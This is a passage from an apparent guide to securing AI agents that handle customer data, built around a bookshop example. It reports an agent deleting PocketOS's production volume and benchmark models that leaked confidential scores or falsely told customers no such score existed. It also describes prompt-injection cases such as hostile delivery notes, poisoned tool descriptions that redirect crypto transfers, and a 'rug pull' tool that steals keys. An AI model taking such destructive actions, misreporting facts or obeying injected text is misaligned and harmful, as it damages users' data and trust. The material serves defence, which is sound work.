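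2. A role named `support_agent` answers customers' questions about their orders. It can read data but can't add, change or delete any.
3. The role can read only certain columns, such as an order's date and status. It can't read the delivery note, so an attacker can't use that field to give the agent instructions.
4. Row-level security limits the role to the current customer's orders. The database adds this condition to every query, whether or not the agent includes it.
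5. For the few changes that customers may request, the owner writes narrow functions, such as one that cancels an order.

The agent mustn't be able to choose who the current customer is. The service that holds the database passwords outside the sandbox can take the customer's number from the website login and write it in a table that the agent can't change. It then runs the agent's queries as `support_agent`. The set-up for steps 2 to 4 looks like this:

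```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, placed_on, status)
  ON orders TO support_agent;

CREATE TABLE current_case (
  role_name name PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer
);
GRANT SELECT ON current_case TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_customer ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = (
    SELECT c.customer_id FROM current_case c
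    WHERE c.role_name = current_user));
```

Suppose customer 1042 asks about a recent order. The database allows this query:

```sql
SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE placed_on >= '2026-11-20';
```

The query doesn't mention a customer, but it returns only orders that belong to customer 1042. The database refuses the next one with a "permission denied" error, because the role has no right to read addresses:

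```sql
SELECT id, delivery_address FROM orders;
```

A command to delete orders would fail the same way. But if the agent looks up another customer's order by number, the database returns an empty result instead of an error. The agent might then tell the customer that the order doesn't exist, so its instructions should explain what an empty result can mean.

Several details are easy to get wrong:

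- PostgreSQL doesn't normally apply row-level security to administrators or to the table's owner. If the agent logs in as either, the policy does nothing.
- Any other account without a policy of its own gets no rows at all. If the website uses such an account, its order pages will suddenly be empty.
- Developers often keep the current customer's number in a session setting instead of a table. An agent that writes its own SQL can change that setting, even from inside a `SELECT` query, and read someone else's orders.
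- The table above allows one conversation at a time for each role. A busier shop would need more roles, or a service that runs only a few fixed queries.

The function for cancelling orders would accept an order number, check that the order belongs to the current customer and hasn't shipped, and change its status. The function needs more rights than the agent has, so it can't rely on the row policy to check the customer. PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function by default, so the owner should revoke that right and grant it only to the accounts that need it. An agent that misuses this function can cancel one customer's unshipped orders, which is annoying but easy to reverse.

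The owner's question about last week's late orders covers all customers, so the agent needs another role to answer it. That role could read the number, date and status of every customer's orders, but not names or addresses.

None of these roles would have protected PocketOS, because its agent deleted the disk without logging in to the database. The bookshop's hosting token therefore needs its own protection.

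### Test data without real customers

For work on the checkout page, the owner could give the agent a masked copy of the live database, with false names, emails and addresses. The copy keeps the odd cases that break software, such as an order with 90 books. But it can also keep names or phone numbers that customers sometimes type into delivery notes, and an unusual order history can identify someone even without a name. Someone other than the agent should run the masking, because it requires access to the real data.

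Synthetic data avoids these problems because software invents the records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic records from two fictional companies to test agents for Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships. A language model wrote the records to fit Salesforce's real database structure, and the team checked them for duplicates, formatting errors and implausible content. The two companies had 29,101 and 54,569 records. Among professionals who tried the systems, 66.7% rated the first as realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% gave the second those ratings.

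Those ratings are decent, but about a third of the professionals were less convinced. The bookshop could start with synthetic records and add the strange cases by hand as it finds them.

### Delayed deletion, backups and restore tests

The live database needs protection against mistakes that get past the account limits. The measures below overlap, but each covers something the others miss.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
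| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed deletion | A deletion that someone notices in time | Overwritten records and leaks |
| Separately controlled backups | Damage that someone discovers later, or the loss of the whole hosting account | Leaks, and changes made since the last backup |
| Restore tests | Backups that turn out to be missing or unreadable | Errors that the test doesn't look for |

Delayed deletion also works only at the level where someone has set it up. Railway's 48-hour delay covers volumes, not commands inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings, customers and financial records to a command that deletes a whole group of tables. A forum reply explained that this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's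 own system. To protect individual orders, the bookshop could have its functions mark a row as deleted and let a separate account remove it a month later.

Crane wants hosting companies to require confirmation of destructive requests in a form an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name into a box wouldn't be enough, since an agent can do that too. A code sent to the owner's phone might work, as long as the agent can't read the owner's messages.

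Backups need their own account for the same reason the live database does. At DataTalks.Club, one command deleted the database and its snapshots because Terraform managed them together. Grigorev now keeps extra copies outside Terraform, in storage that retains earlier versions of each file, and has turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in Amazon's systems. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still turn off this protection from the command line. An agent with an administrator's credentials could do the same, which is a good reason for Grigorev's decision to stop letting agents run any Terraform commands.

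Grigorev also tests the backups every night:

1. At 2 a.m., Amazon makes its usual automatic backup.
2. At about 3 a.m., a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another program runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table.
4. If the query works, the program stops the new database but keeps it as a spare, then deletes the previous day's spare.

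A row count is a good test of whether the backup opens, but not of whether the rows are correct. If the bookshop's agent puts the wrong address on four hundred accounts, the count stays the same. The shop should also check a few known records, and keep some backups for several months in case nobody notices a mistake right away.

Restoring the whole backup would then erase every order placed since it was made. It is safer to restore the backup as a second database and copy only the correct addresses back. Replit keeps the current data when a user restores a backup, but recovering that data requires help from Replit's support staff.

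Every backup and spare database is another copy of the customer records that someone could leak, so each needs the same access limits as the original. Under data-protection law in the EU and the UK, customers can often require a business to erase their data, so the shop can't keep "deleted" rows forever. It also needs a list of past erasures so that it can repeat them whenever it restores an old backup.

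### Can agents keep a secret?

Limiting what an agent's account can read only prevents the disclosure of data that the agent doesn't need. An agent that drafts replies to customers may have to read a complaint, the staff's notes about it and another customer's order to write a correct answer, and then decide what to leave out of the reply.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues asked nine models for information that an agent should refuse to give out: other customers' personal details, internal sales figures and unpublished company rules. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the time. Adding guidelines about confidential information raised refusal rates by varying amounts. GPT-4o mini improved the most, to 62.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success on two kinds of customer-service task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Across the models, refusal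 rates usually improved less in longer conversations.

A refusal test is fairly crude, since an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder skill of passing on some information while holding back the rest. It used 125 workplace scenarios, such as reporting to a manager or emailing an outside partner. In each, the agent normally found four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get.

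| Model | Cases with at least one leak | Needed facts passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

The models that passed on more of the needed facts also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest leaks, but it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Agents were generally more careful with people outside the company than with colleagues, and leaked more when writing to superiors than to junior staff. Another model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

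More recent models still have this problem. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (October 2026), Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in simulated business software that their company sells. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (about 11%), the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience or tried to. Only one model never did this. The rate would be higher if it covered only the tasks with a secret to reveal.

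In one task, a customer asks how its account is doing, and the answer appears next to a confidential score for how likely the customer is to leave. Twelve models told the customer the score at least once, and seven did so in all three runs. Some others kept the score secret but falsely told the customer that no such score existed.

A model's record in one kind of work is a poor guide to its record in another. GPT-6 Astra made no serious mistakes in 15 runs on tickets with patient data, but it made them in 12 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 made serious mistakes in only 3 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents, but in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and orders. These totals include false claims and other violations as well as leaks.

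Most of the tasks used instructions that didn't mention safety or who could receive which data, so a company with clear rules might get better results. But even with rules, the agent has to make difficult judgements. In one task, a Slack message and a note say that the company now shares the score with customers, and the agent should share it. In another, Slack messages say a solved support ticket is open again, and the agent should not believe them. Sixteen of the 19 models got the second task wrong at least once.

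Sadon and colleagues recommend using software outside the model to check every outgoing reply for confidential fields. This would catch a score copied exactly, but probably not a paraphrase such as "your account is one of our riskiest". Limiting which columns the agent can read would be simpler for the task with the score, because an agent that answers customers doesn't need to see the score.

### Labels that follow the data

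Information-flow control handles cases where the agent needs the confidential data. The harness labels each piece of data, combines the labels whenever the agent combines the data, and checks the resulting label before any data leaves the system. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), found that only information-flow control covered both leaks from combining separate pieces of data and leaks that build up over several sessions.

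Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Its labels have two parts. One is whether the data is trusted, and the other is the set of people who may read it. If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

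Suppose the bookshop's owner asks the agent to email customer 1042 about a late order. This time the agent may read the delivery note, which the staff and that customer may both read. With FIDES, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent requests the order. The harness labels the status as trusted and the delivery note as untrusted, because a customer typed it.
2. The harness gives the status to the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions. It stores the note in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
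3. The planning model asks a second model to summarise the note. The second model has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions in the note. The summary goes into another variable with the same label as the note.
4. The planning model requests an email to customer 1042 that contains the status and the summary. The harness fills in the summary without showing it to the planning model.
5. Before sending, the harness checks that the decision to send came only from trusted text and that customer 1042 may read everything in the email. Both are true, so the email goes out.

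If the second model had also used a supplier's price that only staff may read, the combined label would allow only staff to read the email, so the harness would block it. Rewording the price wouldn't get the email through, because the label applies to anything the model writes after reading the price.

This depends on requiring both checks in step 5. A later version from the same group requires only one of them for tools that send data out, on the assumption that a decision based on trusted text is intentional. That stops an attacker from stealing data, but it wouldn't stop an agent from carelessly including the supplier's price in an email the owner asked for.

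Sometimes the planning model needs a variable's contents to choose the next step. FIDES lets the model read the variable, but treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted. The planning model can also query the second model for only a yes or no, such as whether the note mentions a new address. That answer can't carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy could allow the agent to act on it.

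### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The number of successful prompt injections fell from 152 without any defence to zero with the checks on. However, the team labelled a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack that used it, which makes the result less impressive because a real company has to work out for itself where attacks might come from.

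The checks also stopped the agent from finishing many harmless tasks:

| Tasks | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

"Labels only" means the agent has the same kind of checks but no variables, so a single untrusted email restricts everything it does afterwards. The variables help a great deal except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used them incorrectly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's result there from 41% to 68%. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are supposed to prevent.

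Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because it has to finish without help, while an unprotected agent in real use would keep stopping for a person's approval. Their version, Prudentia, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for data. If an email contains ten harmless chores, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

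Finer labels can also reduce how much harmless work gets blocked. Hegelich and colleagues tried a yes-or-no label for untrusted data on 12 harmless programming jobs, and it blocked 10. Their own scheme, which has four levels of trust and two of sensitivity, blocked none of the jobs and stopped all 12 of their multi-step attacks. These were small sets of tests that they wrote themselves.

### What labels miss

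FIDES depends on a person or program labeling the data correctly. If the bookshop forgets to mark staff notes as private, FIDES will let the agent send them to anyone. CaMeL, a similar system, also depends on correct labels, but it is stricter about planning and doesn't let the plan change in response to what the tools return.

FIDES tracks the data itself, but not what someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts a fraud-checking company only when a customer has a disputed payment, the company learns about the dispute from the request alone. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because doing so would prevent the agent from taking almost any outside action after reading private data.

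An attacker can still affect what the agent writes. In the example above, the delivery note could cause the second model to produce a false or empty summary, and the email would pass both checks. The owner could require the text of emails to be trusted too, but then the agent could never quote or summarise anything a customer wrote.

Labels also do little to prevent honest mistakes and overeager actions. Crane's account of PocketOS involves no attacker and no malicious text. If the harness had labelled everything in that session as trusted, the request to delete the volume would have passed the check.

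## What the Model Context Protocol standardises and what it leaves unprotected

Several of the bookshop's protections depend on a small service outside the sandbox that holds the database password and runs a few approved queries. The agent needs to find this service, learn what it can do and call it. The most common way to do this is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises the messages between agents and tools. MCP doesn't confine the service, though, and it can't determine whether a call is a good idea.

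### 200 connectors or 30 implementations

Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool. Connecting 10 applications to 20 tools would take 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, so 10 + 20 = 30 implementations are enough.

The saving is usually smaller in practice. Few companies need all 200 connections, and a company with one agent and one database needs one connector with or without the protocol. Each server also needs its own login, error handling and tests. The count also leaves out how well a model uses each interface, which may depend partly on the model's training.

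Two programs can also follow the standard and still not work well together. The Model Context Protocol roadmap from August 2026 notes that a tool can return the same output in more than one form, and its developer can't know which form an application will give to the model. A server with a hundred tools also takes up space in the model's context before the user has asked anything, and models tend to choose less well from longer lists of tools.

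### One question about an order

In MCP's terms, the application that runs the agent is the host, and a client inside it manages the connection to each server. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format for requests and replies.

Suppose the bookshop's service is an MCP server with a tool for looking up orders. When a customer asks about order 5127, the exchange goes like this:

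1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the name, description and schema of each tool.
2. The harness adds these descriptions to the prompt.
3. The model requests the order tool. The harness applies its permission rules, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` request.
4. The server checks the order number, looks up the order through a database role with limited rights, and returns the result.
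5. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes an answer.

The formats below follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification. In step 1, the server could describe its tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order_status",
  "description": "Return the date and status of one order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
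      "order_id": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The request in step 3 names the tool and supplies the order number. (Every real request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version.)

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order_status",
    "arguments": { "order_id": 5127 }
  }
}
```

The server's reply has the same `id`, so the client can match it to the request:

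```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Placed 27 November, not yet shipped" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the lookup fails, the server can set `isError` to true and explain why in words the model can use. For example, if the agent looks up another customer's order, the server could reply "This customer has no order with that number" instead of returning the database's empty result.

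This tool accepts only a whole number, but MCP also allows tools with much broader inputs. One example in the specification, `execute_sql`, accepts any database query as text, so an agent could use it to delete everything the server's database account has permission to delete.

### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere, and the risks are quite different.

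| | Local server | Remote server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it runs | On the user's computer, usually as a program that the harness starts | On its operator's computers |
| How messages travel | Through the program's standard input and output | Over HTTP, like web traffic |
| What it can reach | Normally, everything the user's account can | The operator's systems, plus whatever the agent sends |
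| Where it gets credentials | From the environment it starts in | Usually from a token that the client sends |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can edit its files or publish an update that the user installs | The operator, at any time |

A remote server can't open the files on the bookshop's laptop, but its operator receives every argument the agent sends, and the shop's owner can't inspect the server's code. With a local server, the owner can read the code, stay on a version that someone has checked, and run it in a container. Few people are likely to do all of this, so a local server often has more access than a remote one without being checked any more carefully.

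### How MCP became a shared standard

David Soria Parra proposed the protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on November 25 that year. According to the project's second-anniversary post, reproduced in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), the project adopted formal rules for proposing and approving changes in July 2025. That December, it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which also oversees widely used software such as Kubernetes.

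The move gave MCP an owner that doesn't sell AI models. This matters to Anthropic's competitors, who would otherwise depend on a standard that Anthropic could change alone. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon now help develop MCP.

By November 2026, MCP's software development kits had been downloaded more than 5 billion times, including over 4.5 billion in the preceding 12 months. These figures are evidence of rapid growth, but they don't measure how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

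The protocol's current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date and is the largest revision so far. In November 2026, the project announced that it would publish two versions a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Optional extensions have their own schedules. One extension, now stable, lets employees use a single sign-in for all the servers their company has approved. Another, in beta, lets agents react to events such as a new email.

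### Requests that stand on their own

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake and could then share a session, in which the server kept information about the client between requests. Sessions made it harder to run a busy service on several machines, because the operator had to share the session data between machines or send each client back to the same one.

The new version of the protocol is stateless, with no handshake or sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of what the client supports, so any machine can answer it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

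Some tasks still need memory between calls. If the bookshop's agent fills a shopping basket, the server can create the basket and return a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. But the model could send the handle of someone else's basket, by mistake or because it was manipulated, so the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. If the server has no login, anyone with the handle can use the basket, so the handle should be hard to guess and expire after a while.

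Other changes in this version make it easier to restrict or confirm calls:

- The name of the tool now appears in a header outside the main message. A company can put a gateway in front of its servers that blocks `cancel_order` without reading the rest of the request. The specification also defines an error for headers that don't match the message, because a request could otherwise name a harmless tool in the header and a harmful one inside.
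- A server can return a different list of tools depending on the client's token, but not on earlier requests. An agent with a read-only token might never see a tool for cancelling orders.
- A server can respond to a call with a question for the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, plans to use the last feature to confirm queries that would delete data, according to its head of product, quoted in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. This could prevent many accidents. But after PocketOS lost its database, Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself. This feature doesn't guarantee that, because the client sends the answer and the server can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. A stricter server could require the user to confirm on a web page, behind a login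 that the agent can't use.

### Tokens for one particular server

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Remote servers that use it should follow a version of OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Suppose the bookshop's courier runs an MCP server at `mcp.courier.example`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the first connection goes roughly like this:

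1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and directs the client to a document that names the courier's authorisation server, which handles logins. The refusal can also list the scopes (the particular rights) that the request needs.
2. The client records the authorisation server's identity and opens its login page in the owner's browser. The login request names the MCP server that will receive the token: `resource=https://mcp.courier.example`.
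3. The owner logs in and approves the access. The authorisation server sends a code back through the browser, ideally with its own identity attached.
4. If that identity differs from the one in step 2, the client rejects the code. Otherwise, it exchanges the code for a token.
5. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server must check that the token is meant for it.

The `resource` value in step 2 protects users from look-alike servers, as den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* explains. Suppose the bookshop's owner searches the web for a courier server and finds a fake one. The fake server directs the client to the real courier's login page, so nothing looks wrong when the owner logs in. If the token from that login worked anywhere, the fake server could use it to control the owner's account with the real courier. But the token names the fake server as its recipient,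 so the real courier's server rejects it. This protection works only if the courier's authorisation server supports it.

The 2026-07-28 version added the comparison in step 4, which prevents an attacker who runs one authorisation server from obtaining a code that a different, honest one issued. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include their identity, but the project expects to require this in a later version.

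Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to another service. If the courier's server needs data from a mapping company, it must get a separate token. Otherwise, a token that the owner approved for one service could be used at several.

Someone who steals a token can still use it at the server it was issued for. Narrow scopes and short lifetimes limit the damage, and the project is also working on tokens that only the original client can use. Its roadmap also lists as a weakness that the login process assumes a person is at a browser, which doesn't suit an agent running unattended in the cloud.

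A client's scopes can also grow over time. If a call needs a right that the token lacks, the server should name the missing scope, and the client should request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. This saves the owner from approving the old rights again. But if the owner keeps clicking "approve", a client that could at first only read delivery statuses may end up able to redirect parcels.

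None of this helps a server decide whether an action is wise. If the owner has allowed the agent to redirect parcels and a malicious delivery note leads it to do so, the request still passes every OAuth check, because its token is genuine and has the correct recipient and scope. Gertler and colleagues similarly distinguish sandboxes from permissions, noting that a properly isolated program can still do something destructive that nobody authorised.

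### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

MCP lets servers attach labels, called annotations, to their tools. A harness can use them to decide when to ask the user. In a post from March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four yes-or-no labels:

| Label | Meaning | Value if the server omits it | What a harness might do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the approval prompt if the value is yes |
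| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | Yes | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if the value is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Treat its results as possibly malicious |

A harness that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. The bookshop's owner could label `get_order_status` as read-only and `cancel_order` as destructive. The harness would then run most lookups immediately and require approval before a cancellation, which should reduce approval fatigue.

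Each server writes its own labels, so a malicious server can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. When the project was considering the labels, Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The project decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints from servers they don't otherwise trust. But according to the post, most clients trust a server once it is installed, so this rule probably offers little protection to someone who has just installed a malicious one.

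At the time of the post, no MCP client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in approval prompts. GitHub's read-only mode was the closest equivalent, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

A label set in good faith can also mislead. The owner might reasonably set `openWorldHint` to `false` for a tool that searches the bookshop's own database, because the database seems to be a closed system. But if the tool returns delivery notes, its results include text that strangers typed into the website.

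Tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The bookshop's agent would have all three if it could read customer records, read delivery notes and upload files to GitHub. Each of those tools might come from a different MCP server with accurate labels, and no server would have information about the others. The harness is better placed to detect the combination, and it could require approval for uploads once the agent has read a delivery note. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals for new or changed labels, some of which would make such rules easier to write.

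The project's own advice is to use labels for convenience and to rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

### A permission system for local servers

Local MCP servers have the user's full access unless someone restricts them, and the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious server that offers Google Maps searches. Its code sets the address for requests to Google's, then replaces it with an attacker's address assembled from a list of numbers. Someone skimming the code could easily miss this, and the tool's description gives no sign of it.

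AgentBound is a permission system modelled on the one for Android apps. A file called a manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user chooses exactly which folders and websites it can access. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that can reach nothing else. The server's code doesn't need to change. For the bookshop's order service, the manifest would list access to the network and to the variable that holds the database password, but not to files.

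In one study, language models wrote manifests for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed to connect to the network, 80% to read environment variables (where many programs keep their keys) and 74% to read files. Many servers therefore have a legitimate need for the kinds of access a thief would want, so exactly which folders and websites a server can reach matters more than the general categories of access.

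The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct according to the servers' developers, but this figure comes from only 21 developers, 17 of whom accepted the manifest and four of whom rejected it. The team had sent manifests to 96 projects, and about three-quarters never replied. In a more useful check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched exactly for 28 servers, and most of the others differed by a single permission. Most errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly but wouldn't expose the user's files.

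In the security tests, AgentBound stopped a server the team had written to steal SSH keys. It also stopped two of four servers with known attacks and six of ten from a public training set, plus parts of a seventh. One of the attacks it missed was an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. The policy had to allow the server's database connection, because the server needed it to work.

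These results are encouraging, but the team itself wrote or checked the manifests for the malicious servers. In real use, an attacker would write the manifest and ask for as much access as users might plausibly grant. At start-up, AgentBound also installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so a malicious installer could try to send out whatever the container already holds.

AgentBound adds little delay. Starting a server took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, and ordinary operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average.

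### Tools that change after approval

In a rug pull, a server works normally until people trust it and then changes. In one attack that AgentBound stopped, a weather tool worked as expected for its first few calls. Its description then changed to include an instruction to read a configuration file and retrieve the keys in it.

MCP allows tools to change, since developers need to fix and improve them. A server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the specification's rules for tools don't require the client to ask the user for approval again. Rashidi points out that this is the same kind of problem as the older one in which a program checks a file, someone swaps it, and the program then uses the replacement.

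A harness can guard against such a swap by saving the description and schema that the user approved, comparing them with the current ones before each call, and asking for approval again if they differ. This would catch the weather tool, but not a server that keeps the same description and starts copying every order number to an attacker.

For a local server, the owner can prevent such a change by installing one fixed version and turning off automatic updates, though this also delays security fixes. For a remote server, only the operator controls the code. If the courier sold its business or an attacker broke into its systems, `get_delivery_status` would look the same to the bookshop's agent. The owner can only limit what the tool receives, for example by sending a parcel number and no customer details.

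### Instructions in descriptions and results

A server can also mislead an agent without misusing its access. One server in the AgentBound tests offered a tool for checking the time. The tool's description included an instruction that whenever the model transferred cryptocurrency with a different server's tool, it should send the money to a certain address first. AgentBound couldn't stop this, because the time server only supplied text and the wallet server had permission to make the transfer.

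This works because the harness puts the descriptions from every connected server into the same prompt, so the model doesn't have to call the malicious tool to be affected by it. Poisoned tools may be fairly rare, though. Bühler and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues in which a scanner found them in about 5% of 73 servers. That is only about four servers, so the true rate could be quite different.

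A server that isn't malicious can also deliver harmful instructions, even when it returns exactly the data the agent requested. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability involving the Cursor code editor and Supabase's MCP server, which gave the agent access to a database. Text from outside users reached the agent through the same workflow as trusted commands, so the agent could follow instructions in that text using its own authority.

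The specification requires servers to sanitise their output and recommends that clients check results before giving them to the model. Both are easy for a number or a date, but much harder for a delivery note. A filter cannot reliably determine whether "Please send this to my office instead" is a customer's ordinary request or the start of a theft.

With the new confirmation feature, Supabase's server could ask the user before deleting orders if a malicious note led the agent to try it. But a server that confirms only deletions would return customer records without asking, and the agent could then pass them to another tool that sends them out. To prevent that, the bookshop has to restrict which records the server's database role can read and where the agent can send them.

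## Whether models do better with tools they were trained on

MCP lets almost any agent connect to the bookshop's order service, but a model can still use one tool well and another tool for the same job badly. Training with a tool does matter, but the tool's design and the range of things it can do seem to matter at least as much. Many developers suspect that models do best with the tools they were trained on, which would be a good reason to copy those tools, but the evidence for this is mixed.

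### Formats, tools and the shell

A model can be familiar with a message format, a particular tool, or a general interface such as the shell, and these kinds of familiarity are easy to confuse.

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the provider's server turns the tool descriptions into prompt text, and the model writes its call in a format it learned in training. The model never sees MCP's own messages, so a model that is "good at MCP" is mostly one that has practiced reading unfamiliar schemas and filling in the arguments.

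Familiarity with a particular tool is much narrower. Suppose the bookshop's agent has to correct one line in `checkout.py`. Codex, Claude Code and Pi (an open-source coding agent) each have a different tool for this. In simplified form, the three requests look like this:

```text
Codex (apply_patch)
  -total = price
  +total = price * quantity

Claude Code (Edit)
  file_path:  checkout.py
  old_string: total = price
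  new_string: total = price * quantity

Pi (edit)
  path:  checkout.py
  edits: [ { oldText: total = price,
             newText: total = price * quantity } ]
```

An MCP server could offer any of these. The protocol standardises how a server describes a tool, not what the arguments are called or what the tool does with them.

According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, developers who use the tool don't supply a schema, because the model already knows the format. The developer's own program still has to make each change, and OpenAI recommends that it refuse to edit files outside the allowed folders.

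Models learn the shell in pre-training, the first stage, from a huge body of text that includes manual pages, tutorials and decades of questions and answers. Tool schemas are newer, and models learn them mainly in post-training, the later stage that uses selected examples and practice. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) attributes this argument to Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. On this view, a new command-line program is easy for a model because it works like thousands of others, and the model can read its help text when needed.

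### How models practise on tools

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes training on large amounts of artificial tool use. The process went roughly like this:

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 MCP tools from GitHub and kept those with good enough descriptions, according to Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models*. It also invented tools, and an online summary, *kimi K2*, puts the collection at more than 20,000.
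2. It created many agents with different sets of tools, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success.
3. It simulated the agents' work on these tasks over many turns. For some tasks, such as programming, it ran the code for real.
4. It trained the model to imitate the resulting examples.
5. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

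Imitation (step 4) teaches the model the exact form of a call. Reinforcement learning (step 5) rewards the model for finishing a task, so it can also reward a slightly wrong call if the practice harness repairs the mistake.

Later projects follow a similar pattern. *TOUCAN* (2025) offers 1.5 million artificial examples made with real MCP servers. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a model to build and check whole MCP environments, removes failed tool calls from the examples, and then applies reinforcement learning. It also sets apart tools that need a user's authorisation or physical presence, which the agent may not run alone. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes open-source software for this kind of training.

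In November 2026, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published *K2-Horizon*, which describes six models unrelated to Moonshot's. The team added examples of agents at work to the training data well before post-training. For the largest model, they then trained an expert in tool use and merged it with four other experts. The merged model still had weaknesses, including with unfamiliar harness formats, so the team trained it on a final round of examples to fix them. This is good evidence that a model well practiced in using tools can still struggle in a new harness, and that its developers thought more training would help.

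Outsiders usually can't find out which tools a model was trained on. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models all relied mainly on artificial data for this training, but didn't release it or explain in detail how they made it. *K2-Horizon* is an exception, since its team published the software that generates the data.

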